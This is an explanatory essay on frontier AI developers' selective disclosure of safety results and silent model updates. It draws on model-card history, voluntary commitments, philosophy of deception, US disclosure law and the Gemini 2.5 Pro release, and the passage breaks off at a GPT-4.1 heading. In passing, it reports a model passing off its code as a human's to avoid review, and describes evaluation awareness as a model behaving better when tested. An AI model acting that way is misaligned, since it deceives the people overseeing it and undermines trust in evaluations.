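# Selective disclosure of safety evaluations and silent model updates by frontier AI developers

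## What do developers publish about a model's safety, and who relies on it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before selling access to a model, they run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can or will do something harmful and whether its safeguards work. They then decide how much of the results to publish. Most of what the public learns comes from the system card, which some developers call a model card. It is a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and limits.

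Selective disclosure means publishing some relevant results and leaving out others the developer has. A silent update is a change to a deployed model, or to the software around it, that affects the model's behaviour and that the developer does not announce to users. Whether either practice wrongs anyone depends partly on what developers led outsiders to expect and partly on what those outsiders needed the information for.

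### From two pages to three hundred

Model cards began as a response to commercial face-recognition systems that made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, a problem researchers exposed only after the systems were in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model attach a one- to two-page record with nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper includes two examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

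They wanted each card to give the model's version and its differences from earlier ones, so that users could match a known bug to the right version. They also let developers withhold some information. A card was not to be a "requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques", and they accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of the training data. The format has no built-in check, and *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of whoever writes it.

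Model documentation has grown longer, partly because it now covers general-purpose models that write software, answer medical questions and operate computers, rather than only single-task systems such as smile detectors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, runs to more than 300 pages. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, put the card for that slightly earlier model at 244 pages.

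Companies' model documentation varies a good deal in length and emphasis. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared documents from five frontier developers. They found that xAI's material on Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, Meta's on Llama 4 gave much of its space to environmental footprint and fine-tuning, and OpenAI's on GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. Across these documents and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone. Without a common template, a reader who finds no section on a topic such as deception cannot tell whether the developer did not test for it or tested for it and left out the results.

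Even a long card doesn't cover everything. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data, and training methods of Anthropic's June models as undisclosed.

### What a card contains

The June 2026 card's contents are fairly typical, though fuller than most. It covers one underlying model that Anthropic sells in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a few vetted partners can use it.

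About 55 pages report capability test scores in areas such as coding, mathematics, legal work and health questions. These scores are partly advertising, but they also help in judging safety, since a model that is much better at ordinary programming is probably better at writing cyberattacks.

Dangerous-capability tests address that suspicion directly. They follow the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assesses, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) or a novel one (CB-2). Anthropic treated the June model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. It could have truthfully reported only that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it gave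 readers much more information. It added that this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections work. Testers send harmful requests, both singly and over long conversations, and harmless ones to see whether the model refuses too much. In one sentence of the summary, Anthropic reported that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changing its own chat product's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, had largely fixed these problems. This disclosure may matter more than all the benchmark scores to a company that builds its own counselling app on the model, because such a company normally writes its own system prompt and cannot assume that it has the fix.

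The longest part of the card, almost 120 pages, is an alignment assessment, which examines whether the model deceives people, acts recklessly or tries to get round controls. It also measures evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results in the other chapters are weaker evidence than they look.

Outside testers also evaluated the June model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined its cyber capabilities, its alignment and the robustness of its safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, looked at its ability to automate AI research. The executive summary covers METR's work in a single sentence, in which Anthropic calls the results consistent with its own conclusion.

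Developers use all of this to decide whether to release a model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. The reasoning can be spread across several documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argued that Opus 5 had no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anyone who wants to check that argument also has to read the June card for Fable 5.

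### What outsiders can see at each stage

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and can test any of them. Many safety frameworks provide for such testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes timetables for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment. The public sees almost nothing at this stage and often doesn't know the model exists. Governments may see more. According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, frontier developers have partnered with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluations before deployment. The card published later mostly covers the finished model. Unless it says otherwise, Anthropic reports results only from the final version, so the card may omit a troubling result from halfway through training.

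Internal deployment usually comes next, with staff using the model for their own work before, or without, a public release. The developer then has usage logs and bug reports as well as test scores. The June card has a section of examples from internal use of Mythos 5 and another on its shortcomings compared with human researchers, including an attempt to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Outsiders learn of such episodes when the developer chooses to publish them, generally on release day.

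Outsiders' ability to check a model's safety changes most at release, when customers can try the model, researchers can probe it, and both can compare what they find with the system card. Most people will first see the findings in a shorter form. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and referred readers to the card for the rest. The developer still holds the transcripts, the unreported tests and the version without safeguards. An ordinary researcher can query Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, and so must take many of the dangerous-capability results on trust.

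After release, the developer can retrain the model, swap it for another, rewrite the system prompt or adjust the filters that block requests. Outsiders find out from a published notice or by spotting a difference in behaviour. The June card opens with a changelog that records such changes. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed how one safeguard behaved and revised the description to match. Mamirov and colleagues write that major updates rarely lead to new documentation, but they give no count to support this.

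Software developers have a partial defence in the way they name the model they want. Suppose a company offers a model under two names, "delta-4" and "delta-4-2026-03-01". The dated name is a snapshot, a version that the company says will stay fixed. The short name is an alias, which points to whichever version the company currently serves. If the company finishes a new version in June and redirects the alias, every product that calls "delta-4" starts running on the new model that day, although nobody at the customer's end has changed a line of code. Products that call the dated name carry on as before until the company retires it. (Anthropic also uses "snapshot" for the copies it saves during training, which customers never get to choose between.)

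A card's test results apply to the version the developer tested. A customer who uses an alias may therefore be reading about a model she no longer uses. People who use a chat app often have even less information, because the app may display only a product name.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers published cards before anyone asked them to. What turned the habit into an expectation was a pair of public promises.

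On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth commitment, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, significant performance limitations that affect appropriate use, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

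Companies should report dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the text does not specify who decides what is responsible. A model is "within scope" only if it is more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time of the text, which included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A model that only equalled the best rival would be out of scope, as would one that a company used internally and never released.

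Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined the voluntary commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the same reporting duty but changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in companies well behind the leaders. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), carried by PBS, had already noted that some commitments in the July version called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

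The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. All seven companies from July 2023 signed, as did Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four additions in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

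The Seoul text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains several undertakings on openness. The signatories:

- affirm the existing practice of publicly reporting capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use;
- promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks;
- promise, in paragraph VII, public transparency about how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards;
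- promise, in paragraph VIII, to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks.

Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information". On the most natural reading, both exceptions apply only where the harm would be "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", so the company has to weigh commercial sensitivity against the public's interest in knowing. Even when it withholds information from the public, it should share more detail with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". This is called tiered disclosure, in which a regulator or auditor gets the full information and the public gets a reduced version.

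The scope is also wider than in July 2023, since the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that match the most advanced ones. But neither text sets a deadline for a model's safety report or explicitly requires developers to announce changes to a model already on sale. Critics and companies have argued over these gaps ever since. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, held the company to both promises and to a similar G7 code of October 2023. Some jurisdictions have since added binding laws.

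### Who relies on the information

At the Seoul announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. Published safety information has other uses too, and an omission can be harmless or serious depending on who relies on it.

To decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer about a drug interaction, a user needs to know how often the model invents facts and whether it is weak on medicine. Hardly any users will read the card's 300 pages, so they depend on journalists, reviewers and the developer's own summary. Anything missing from the card will probably be missing from those sources too.

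A business that plans to let a model read incoming email will want the results on prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a message or web page take over the model. Mamirov and colleagues mention hospitals, schools and public agencies as institutions that lack a clear view of model risks and version changes. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which is some evidence that adopters use documentation when they have it. Anyone can download and inspect most of these models. Buyers of a closed frontier model cannot inspect it that way, which should, if anything, make them rely more on its card.

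To interpret a score or repeat a test, researchers need to know the exact model version, settings, and grading method, and whether the safeguards were on. These details can be misreported. According to the June changelog, Anthropic had described a grading change for one benchmark that was not yet in place when it produced the published scores. Anyone who followed the original description would have graded the answers differently and might have attributed the difference in scores to the model.

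A regulator has to decide whether to demand changes, restrict a release or leave it alone. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that disclosure lets the public and policymakers distinguish responsible practices from irresponsible ones. Making that distinction requires comparable reports from different companies, and sometimes details too dangerous to publish. Regulators also need this information early. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) considers who should receive the results at that stage. A card published on release day can help a regulator decide what to do about a model already in use, but it comes too late for the regulator to request another test before release.

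## When does keeping quiet count as deceiving someone?

A developer that leaves a bad test result out of its system card may have deceived its readers, or it may only have failed to inform them. Both can do serious harm, but they are different wrongs, and courts often treat them differently.

### Deceiving people and leaving them in the dark

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the narrow, traditional definition of deception: intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a lie. Someone who packs a suitcase in view of a suspected thief, so that the thief will expect an empty house, deceives him without saying anything. True statements can also deceive. In another of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend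 Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a remark a palter. It closely resembles what lawyers call a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

An attempt to deceive someone counts as deception only if it succeeds. Many philosophers also count it as deception to cause someone to keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up. Suppose a customer tests a model in March and the company replaces it in May under the same name. If the company then assures her that nothing has changed, it deceives her by maintaining her false belief. If it says nothing, it fails to correct her, and the traditional definition of deception does not clearly cover that silence.

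*The Intent to Deceive*, a 1977 paper by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, widened the definition of deception to include omissions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that one person can deceive another by allowing him to acquire a false belief or to keep one. For example, an employee's friend reads in the news that the company's chief executive has resigned for health reasons. The employee knows that the board forced the executive out for mismanaging funds, but she says nothing. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, she has deceived her friend. They also counted it as deception to prevent someone from gaining a true belief, for instance by hiding part of the newspaper so that he never learns of a distant earthquake.

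Mahon doubts that last extension, because ignorance and error are different states. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is does not mistakenly believe it is Riga. Hiding a newspaper from someone produces ignorance, which Mahon would call keeping that person in the dark. Thomas Carson draws a similar distinction in his 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, which covers both ethical theory and business ethics. He gives separate definitions of withholding information, concealing it, telling a half-truth and keeping someone in the dark, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. With these definitions, one can say that a company withheld a result without deceiving anyone, and then ask whether withholding it was wrong.

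Other writers distinguish less sharply between withholding information and giving false information. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance, treats hiding or withholding information as one form of deception and giving wrong or misleading information as another. The psychologist Paul Ekman even classes concealment as lying. The Paul Ekman Group's *Deception* gives the example of someone who lost his job that day and shrugs off his partner's question about work, though it says not everyone would call this a lie.

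The broadest version of this view holds that a company deceives people whenever it withholds information they need to make an informed decision. The broad view is appealing because a hospital that buys the wrong model suffers the same harm whether the developer misinformed it or told it nothing. It also closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise avoid deceiving anyone by publishing nothing.

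But it covers too much. A job applicant who once had depression, and has recovered, does not mention it at the interview. A house buyer who would pay £400,000 offers £360,000, and the seller, who would hold out for more if she knew the buyer's limit, accepts. A woman's friends plan a surprise party for Saturday, and she buys theatre tickets for the same evening. Each of these people keeps back something that could change another person's decision, and does so on purpose. Yet few people would call the applicant a deceiver. The buyer isn't one either, because sellers know that buyers have limits and do not take an opening offer for one. (The party is a less tidy example. Friends who plan one usually end up inventing a cover story, and then they do deceive her, harmlessly.)

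A defender of the broad view can answer that these are all deceptions, but justified ones. But if ordinary privacy and haggling count as deception, then calling something deception no longer creates even a presumption that it is wrong. We would still have to work out in each case whether the other person had a claim to the information, so it is simpler to ask that directly.

The philosopher Joseph Ellin's definition is more promising. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes him as saying that deliberate withholding is deception when "the person not informed is misled into drawing a false conclusion". By this definition, the employee who leaves her friend believing the news story is deceiving him, but the house buyer is not deceiving anyone. The job applicant may also count as deceiving the employer if the employer assumes that she has never been ill, so it seems that the definition must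 also consider what people are entitled to know.

Silence is most likely to lead people to a false conclusion when they have reason to read something into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 California case in which a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took his silence as a "no", and he was guilty of perjury. *Lying by Omission*, which reports five experiments, uses the example of a warrant canary, a notice a company publishes regularly to say that it has received no secret government demand for data. If the notice disappears, readers can infer that the company has received one.

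In *Lying and omissions*, the philosopher Don Fallis analyses deceptive omissions partly through Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Listeners generally assume that speakers are following this rule, so someone who reads a single failure rate in a system card will tend to assume that the developer doesn't have a second, much worse one.

### The grain merchant of Rhodes

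Ancient philosophers debated whether sellers must disclose what they know. In the third book of *De Officiis* (*On Duties*, 44 BC), Cicero describes an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when prices are very high. The merchant knows that other grain ships are on their way, and if he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall. Cicero asks whether he may keep quiet and sell at the famine price.

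Cicero has two Stoics argue the case. Antipater holds that the merchant must tell, because a buyer should know everything the seller knows. People have a duty to serve one another's interests, and by staying silent the merchant would be hiding from hungry people that relief is coming. Antipater's teacher, Diogenes of Babylon, thinks a seller must declare the defects the law requires him to declare and must not trick anyone, but may otherwise get the best price he can. Diogenes distinguishes concealing something from not telling it. He says he is not concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater just because he isn't telling him about it at that moment, even though it would be more useful to know than the price of wheat. He adds that if fellowship obliged people to share every useful fact, it might also oblige them to share their goods, and then nobody could sell anything.

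That is a strong reply to Antipater's rule as stated. Diogenes' position is weaker in Cicero's second case, where a man sells a house that he alone knows is unhealthy, infested with vermin and close to collapse. Diogenes argues that nobody forced the buyer, who could use his own judgement, but the buyer can't judge defects that only the seller knows about.

Cicero decides against both sellers. He accepts that not every silence is concealment, and defines concealment as wanting, for your own profit, to keep people ignorant of something you know and they have an interest in knowing. This is much narrower than Antipater's rule, since it doesn't cover silence about the gods. It still covers the merchant, but arguably also the house buyer with the £400,000 limit, which is a reason not to adopt it as it stands.

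Cicero reports two Roman lawsuits that are closer to the situation of someone buying a closed AI model. In the first, the augurs, priests who watched the sky for omens, ordered Claudius Centumalus to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. He sold the house without mentioning the order, and the judge made him compensate the buyer. In the second, Marius Gratidianus sold a house to Sergius Orata and did not mention in the contract that the property carried a legal burden. Orata had sold him the same house a few years earlier, so Gratidianus's advocate argued that Orata already knew about the burden and had no grounds to complain that he wasn't told.

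### Three legal standards

American law has no single rule on silence. The rules protecting investors, consumers and patients differ in when they require someone to speak and in how they decide which facts are important enough to disclose.

Investors have the least protection against silence alone. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) involved a company whose terminals stored, among other things, a fuel oil that typically contains nearly 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell about 41%.

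An investor, Moab, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids leaving out a material fact needed to keep "statements made" from being misleading. The justices unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. In their example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing to his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. In another, a seller tells a half-truth by disclosing two possible new roads near his land but not a third that might cut through it.

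A separate regulation required companies to describe known trends likely to affect their income, but the justices held that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because it breaks a duty to disclose. Investors can still sue if the omission makes something the company said a half-truth, and the securities regulator can enforce its own disclosure rules. The justices contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11 of the Securities Act, in which Congress did create liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. They declined to say when a statement becomes a misleading half-truth, which is often the hard question.

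The ruling concerns one securities rule and would not decide whether a system card misled a customer, but its distinction is still useful. A developer that publishes a favourable harm rate and withholds a worse one resembles the seller with the third road, while one that publishes no card resembles the child who says nothing. This is somewhat perverse, because a company that discloses more exposes itself to more complaints. Langevoort (2025), writing on securities law, objects to the idea that a company's silence can be fraudulent only if it already had a duty to speak. He traces the idea to an insider-trading case, *Chiarella v. United States*, and argues that the Supreme Court could have treated insider trading as a special problem and considered corporate disclosure separately. Instead, in a later case, the Court extended the requirement to corporate disclosure in a footnote that was not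 necessary to its decision.

Some statutes are narrower still and don't cover statements that are misleading but true. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had taken out three loans totalling $219,000 told a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000. He had borrowed that amount, and later borrowed more. Prosecutors charged him under a law against false statements. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains that the lower courts had thought a misleading statement was enough, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

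In consumer law, whether an omission is deceptive depends on its likely effect on the buyer. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement (FTC, 1983), restated in 2016, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what consumers choose or do, and the agency treats claims and omissions as material if they significantly involve health or safety. It does not have to show that anyone was misled.

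The FTC judges an omission by the overall impression it leaves, so it does not treat every silence as deceptive, even when the missing facts would help consumers. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so failing to disclose that it isn't is a deceptive omission. The price and setting can also mislead buyers, as when a dealer sells a late-model used car at close to list price without revealing a previous use that would lower its value. But the agency dismissed a complaint that a company's unmarked souvenirs, sold in Alaska, led tourists to think Alaskan natives had made them by hand, because nobody had produced evidence that buyers believed this.

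The FTC may call a silence unfair even when it creates no false impression. The agency gives the example of home insulation. Buyers had no standard way to compare products and could not reasonably protect themselves, so a rule required sellers to disclose a rating. *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) concerned a manufacturer that knew its petrol tractors could spout hot fuel and did not warn owners adequately. The FTC found the company's silence unfair rather than deceptive. So a seller can wrong people by leaving them ignorant of a danger, even without giving them a false belief.

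Doctors have a greater duty to disclose what they know. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon did not tell his patient that a back operation carried a risk of paralysis, which the surgeon put at around 1%. After the operation, the patient fell from his hospital bed and became paralysed from the waist down. Many courts at the time measured a doctor's duty by what other doctors usually disclosed. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that standard, partly because it would let the profession decide how much patients may know. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider it significant when deciding on the treatment.

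A doctor does not have to mention dangers the patient already knows about, or disclose risks before treating an unconscious patient in an emergency. The court also allowed silence where the information itself would seriously harm the patient, but warned against using this exception just because a patient might refuse treatment. To win damages, a patient must also show that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have declined the operation. A fact can therefore be important enough to disclose even if knowing it would not have changed the patient's decision.

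*Canterbury* is weak support for a general duty to disclose, because a developer sells to thousands of organisations at once and owes them no duty of care and loyalty comparable to a doctor's. It better supports the claim that customary practice among developers does not settle which safety results matter, since the people who have to act on those results may reasonably need to know more.

### Five questions about a silence

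Taken together, these sources suggest five questions to ask when a company keeps quiet. No court applies this list, and none of the philosophers above proposed it in this form.

1. **Does someone face a decision?** It might be a customer choosing a model, a user wondering whether to trust an answer, or a regulator considering a restriction.

2. **Could the information change it?** The FTC and *Canterbury* both look at this from the side of the person deciding. The measure is a reasonable person in that position, together with anything the company knows about this person's particular needs.

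3. **Did a promise, statement or role entitle them to expect it?** The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 are promises. A published safety figure is a statement, and it creates an expectation that nothing the company holds seriously undercuts it. Selling a product with a danger that only the seller can see is a role of the relevant kind, as in the tractor case. Statutes on AI can also create the expectation directly.

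4. **Could they have learned it otherwise?** Orata already knew about the burden on his house. The FTC likewise considers whether other sources for the missing information exist. A source that costs more than the purchase itself is not much of an answer.

5. **Is there a reason for silence that a narrower disclosure would not meet?** Privacy and security can be good reasons. But if the company could protect them by leaving out one detail, or by telling only a regulator, they do not justify telling nobody anything.

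People have little complaint about someone's silence unless they face a decision that the information could change. Even then, the silence is only unhelpful, not wrong, unless they were entitled to the information. The house buyer does not wrong the seller by keeping quiet about the most he would pay, because the seller has no claim to know it. The complaint is weaker if the information is easy to get elsewhere, and it may fail if the reason for silence is one that even partial disclosure could not satisfy.

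The third question is the most open to dispute. If only promises and statements counted, a developer could avoid the charge of deception by promising nothing and saying little, and investors are in roughly that position under *Macquarie*. Counting roles as well mostly solves this problem, but leaves it somewhat unclear what sellers of AI models owe. Antipater would probably think the list too lenient, and Diogenes would object to any duty beyond what the law already requires.

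Silence is deceptive only if it produced a false belief or left one uncorrected, either by itself or together with something the company said. A "yes" to the first three questions therefore does not prove deception, because wrongful withholding also includes silence that deceives no one.

### A helpline chooses a model

Suppose a charity runs a helpline for people in distress and wants an AI model to handle 10,000 conversations a month. Staff will review the conversations afterwards and follow up on any that went badly, and the charity has decided it can tolerate at most 200 harmful replies a month. The developer's system card gives a rate of one harmful reply per 100 conversations. The charity therefore expects about 100 harmful replies a month and goes ahead.

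The developer ran a second test, using long conversations much like the charity's own, and did not publish the result. If the test found a rate of 3%, the charity should expect 300 harmful replies a month, more than the 200 it can accept, and would not deploy the model. If the test found 1.2%, the charity should expect 120 and would still deploy it. Only the 3% result would therefore be material to this charity. Either result would be material to a helpline that could accept only 110 harmful replies a month.

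Developers rarely know each customer's limit, but they can usually tell that a threefold difference in a rate of harm will matter to many customers and that a difference of a fifth will matter to fewer. Even so, a developer that knew of the 1.2% result would be lying if it claimed in the card that no test had found a rate above 1%, however little the difference mattered in practice.

The size of the test can also be material. If the published 1% came from 5 harmful replies in 500 conversations, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 30 to 230 harmful replies a month. The top of that range exceeds the charity's limit. If it came from 50 harmful replies in 5,000 conversations, the interval is about 0.7% to 1.3%, which is well below the limit. The charity can't tell these two cases apart if the card gives only the percentage.

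The 3% result would have reversed the charity's decision. Because the developer had published a rate for harmful replies, the charity could expect that it wasn't withholding a much worse rate for conversations like the charity's own. The charity could have checked by running 500 trial conversations, which would produce about 15 harmful replies at a 3% rate and about 5 at a 1% rate. But it would have needed people to play callers in distress and clinicians to judge the replies, which a small charity may not be able to afford, and it had no particular reason to doubt the card.

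The developer might say that publishing the test would teach people how to provoke harmful replies. That may justify keeping the test conversations private, but it doesn't justify hiding the rate. One added sentence giving the 3% figure and the general type of conversation would have been enough for the charity. On these facts, the developer wrongfully withheld the result. It also misled the charity, because the card left the charity with a false belief about the risk. If anyone intended that, the developer deceived the charity even on the traditional definition.

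If the developer had published no rate, the charity would not have known the rate, but it would not have held a false belief about it either. It might have taken the silence as a warning and looked elsewhere. If it had bought the model anyway, its complaint would have to be that a seller should disclose a serious hidden danger in its product.

### Can a company deceive if no employee means to?

The developer may have left out the 3% by accident. Perhaps the evaluation team recorded it in an internal database, the person writing the card copied the 1% from an older spreadsheet, and the manager who approved the card had never heard of the second test. The charity would then have a false belief even though everyone acted in good faith.

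On the traditional definition, nobody deceived the charity, because nobody intended to. Carson and other philosophers who hold that view say the company misled it, using "misled" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Chisholm and Feehan allow unintentional deception, and so does Ellin. The disagreement is partly about words, since all of them can agree that the charity needs a correction. It matters more for blame, because "deceived" usually implies dishonesty in a way that "misled" does not.

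The law is similarly divided. The FTC's standard depends on whether the practice is likely to mislead, so the confusion over the spreadsheet would be no defence. But investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must show more than carelessness. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier decision that contrasted the statute behind the rule with section 11, which allows claims based on negligence.

Indifference to the truth falls between a plan to mislead and an honest mistake. Carson considers a definition under which you deceive someone if you cause them to believe something false that you do not believe yourself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no view on whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her under this definition. A company that calls its model suitable for counselling without having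 checked is in the same position.

Company procedures can also keep test results from the people who write about them. Suppose an executive decides that the staff who write system cards will see only the tests a model passed. The writers may be sincere, but the executive foresaw what readers would come to believe and arranged for it. It is fair to say that the company deceived those readers. If the same gap resulted from a reorganisation that nobody thought through, it is better described as carelessness.

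A mistake also stops being innocent once someone with the authority to correct the card learns of the 3% result and decides to leave the published figure alone. The company is then knowingly letting the charity keep a false belief, which Chisholm and Feehan would count as deception by omission. Outsiders can seldom tell from the card alone whether this has happened, but they can still ask the five questions, none of which requires knowing what anyone at the company intended.

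## Why have some models been released before, or without, a safety report?

Buyers of several well-known models had no system card to read on the day the models went on sale, not even an incomplete one like the one the charity had when choosing a helpline model. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but Nolan and Kahn note that the company did not publish its system card until weeks later. Over the next thirteen months, Google, xAI and OpenAI each released products with a late card or no card of their own.

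The companies and people close to them have given four main reasons: that the release was experimental, that the model was not at the frontier, that the company had run the tests but not yet written them up, or that the product used a model that already had a card. Some of these reasons are better than others, and a fair way to compare them is by how much each helps someone who has to decide on launch day whether to use the model.

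### "Experimental": Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, without publishing anything about its safety tests. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives the fullest timeline. PauseAI is not neutral, since it is a campaign group that organised a protest over this release, but press reports support the main dates.

On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini instead told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release experimental. The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, alongside a "Preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The six-page card did not mention outside testers. Google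 added a mention of them on 28 April but did not name them.

The longer report did not come out until late June. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Under that policy, the public can use a model for months before the detailed report is published.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. When the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and a sign of a race to the bottom. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

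The dispute lasted into the summer. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on an open letter that 60 UK parliamentarians signed and PauseAI published. The signatories asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timetable, to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with dates, and to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would rule out an "experimental" exception. Google answered in August that it was keeping its promises, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties check its models, including Gemini 2.5. In April it had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the institute was involved, and its August statement did not give the date or results of the institute's tests.

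PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two of the commitments it made at Seoul. It says Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but this charge is fairly weak because the promise is about testing and Google said it had tested. PauseAI has a stronger case that Google failed to explain how governments take part, since reporters asked directly and waited months for an answer.

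The label "experimental" means that Google might soon change or withdraw the model. A hospital would therefore be unwise to build on it, and a long safety report could soon be out of date. But the label doesn't indicate how often the model gives dangerous advice. It would be a much better reason for releasing the model without a report if only a small group of testers had access. Google also weakened this reason by publishing the April card, which covered a preview, another unfinished product. If Google could write six pages about the preview, it could probably have written a page or two about the version released three weeks earlier.

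### "Not a frontier model": GPT-4.1

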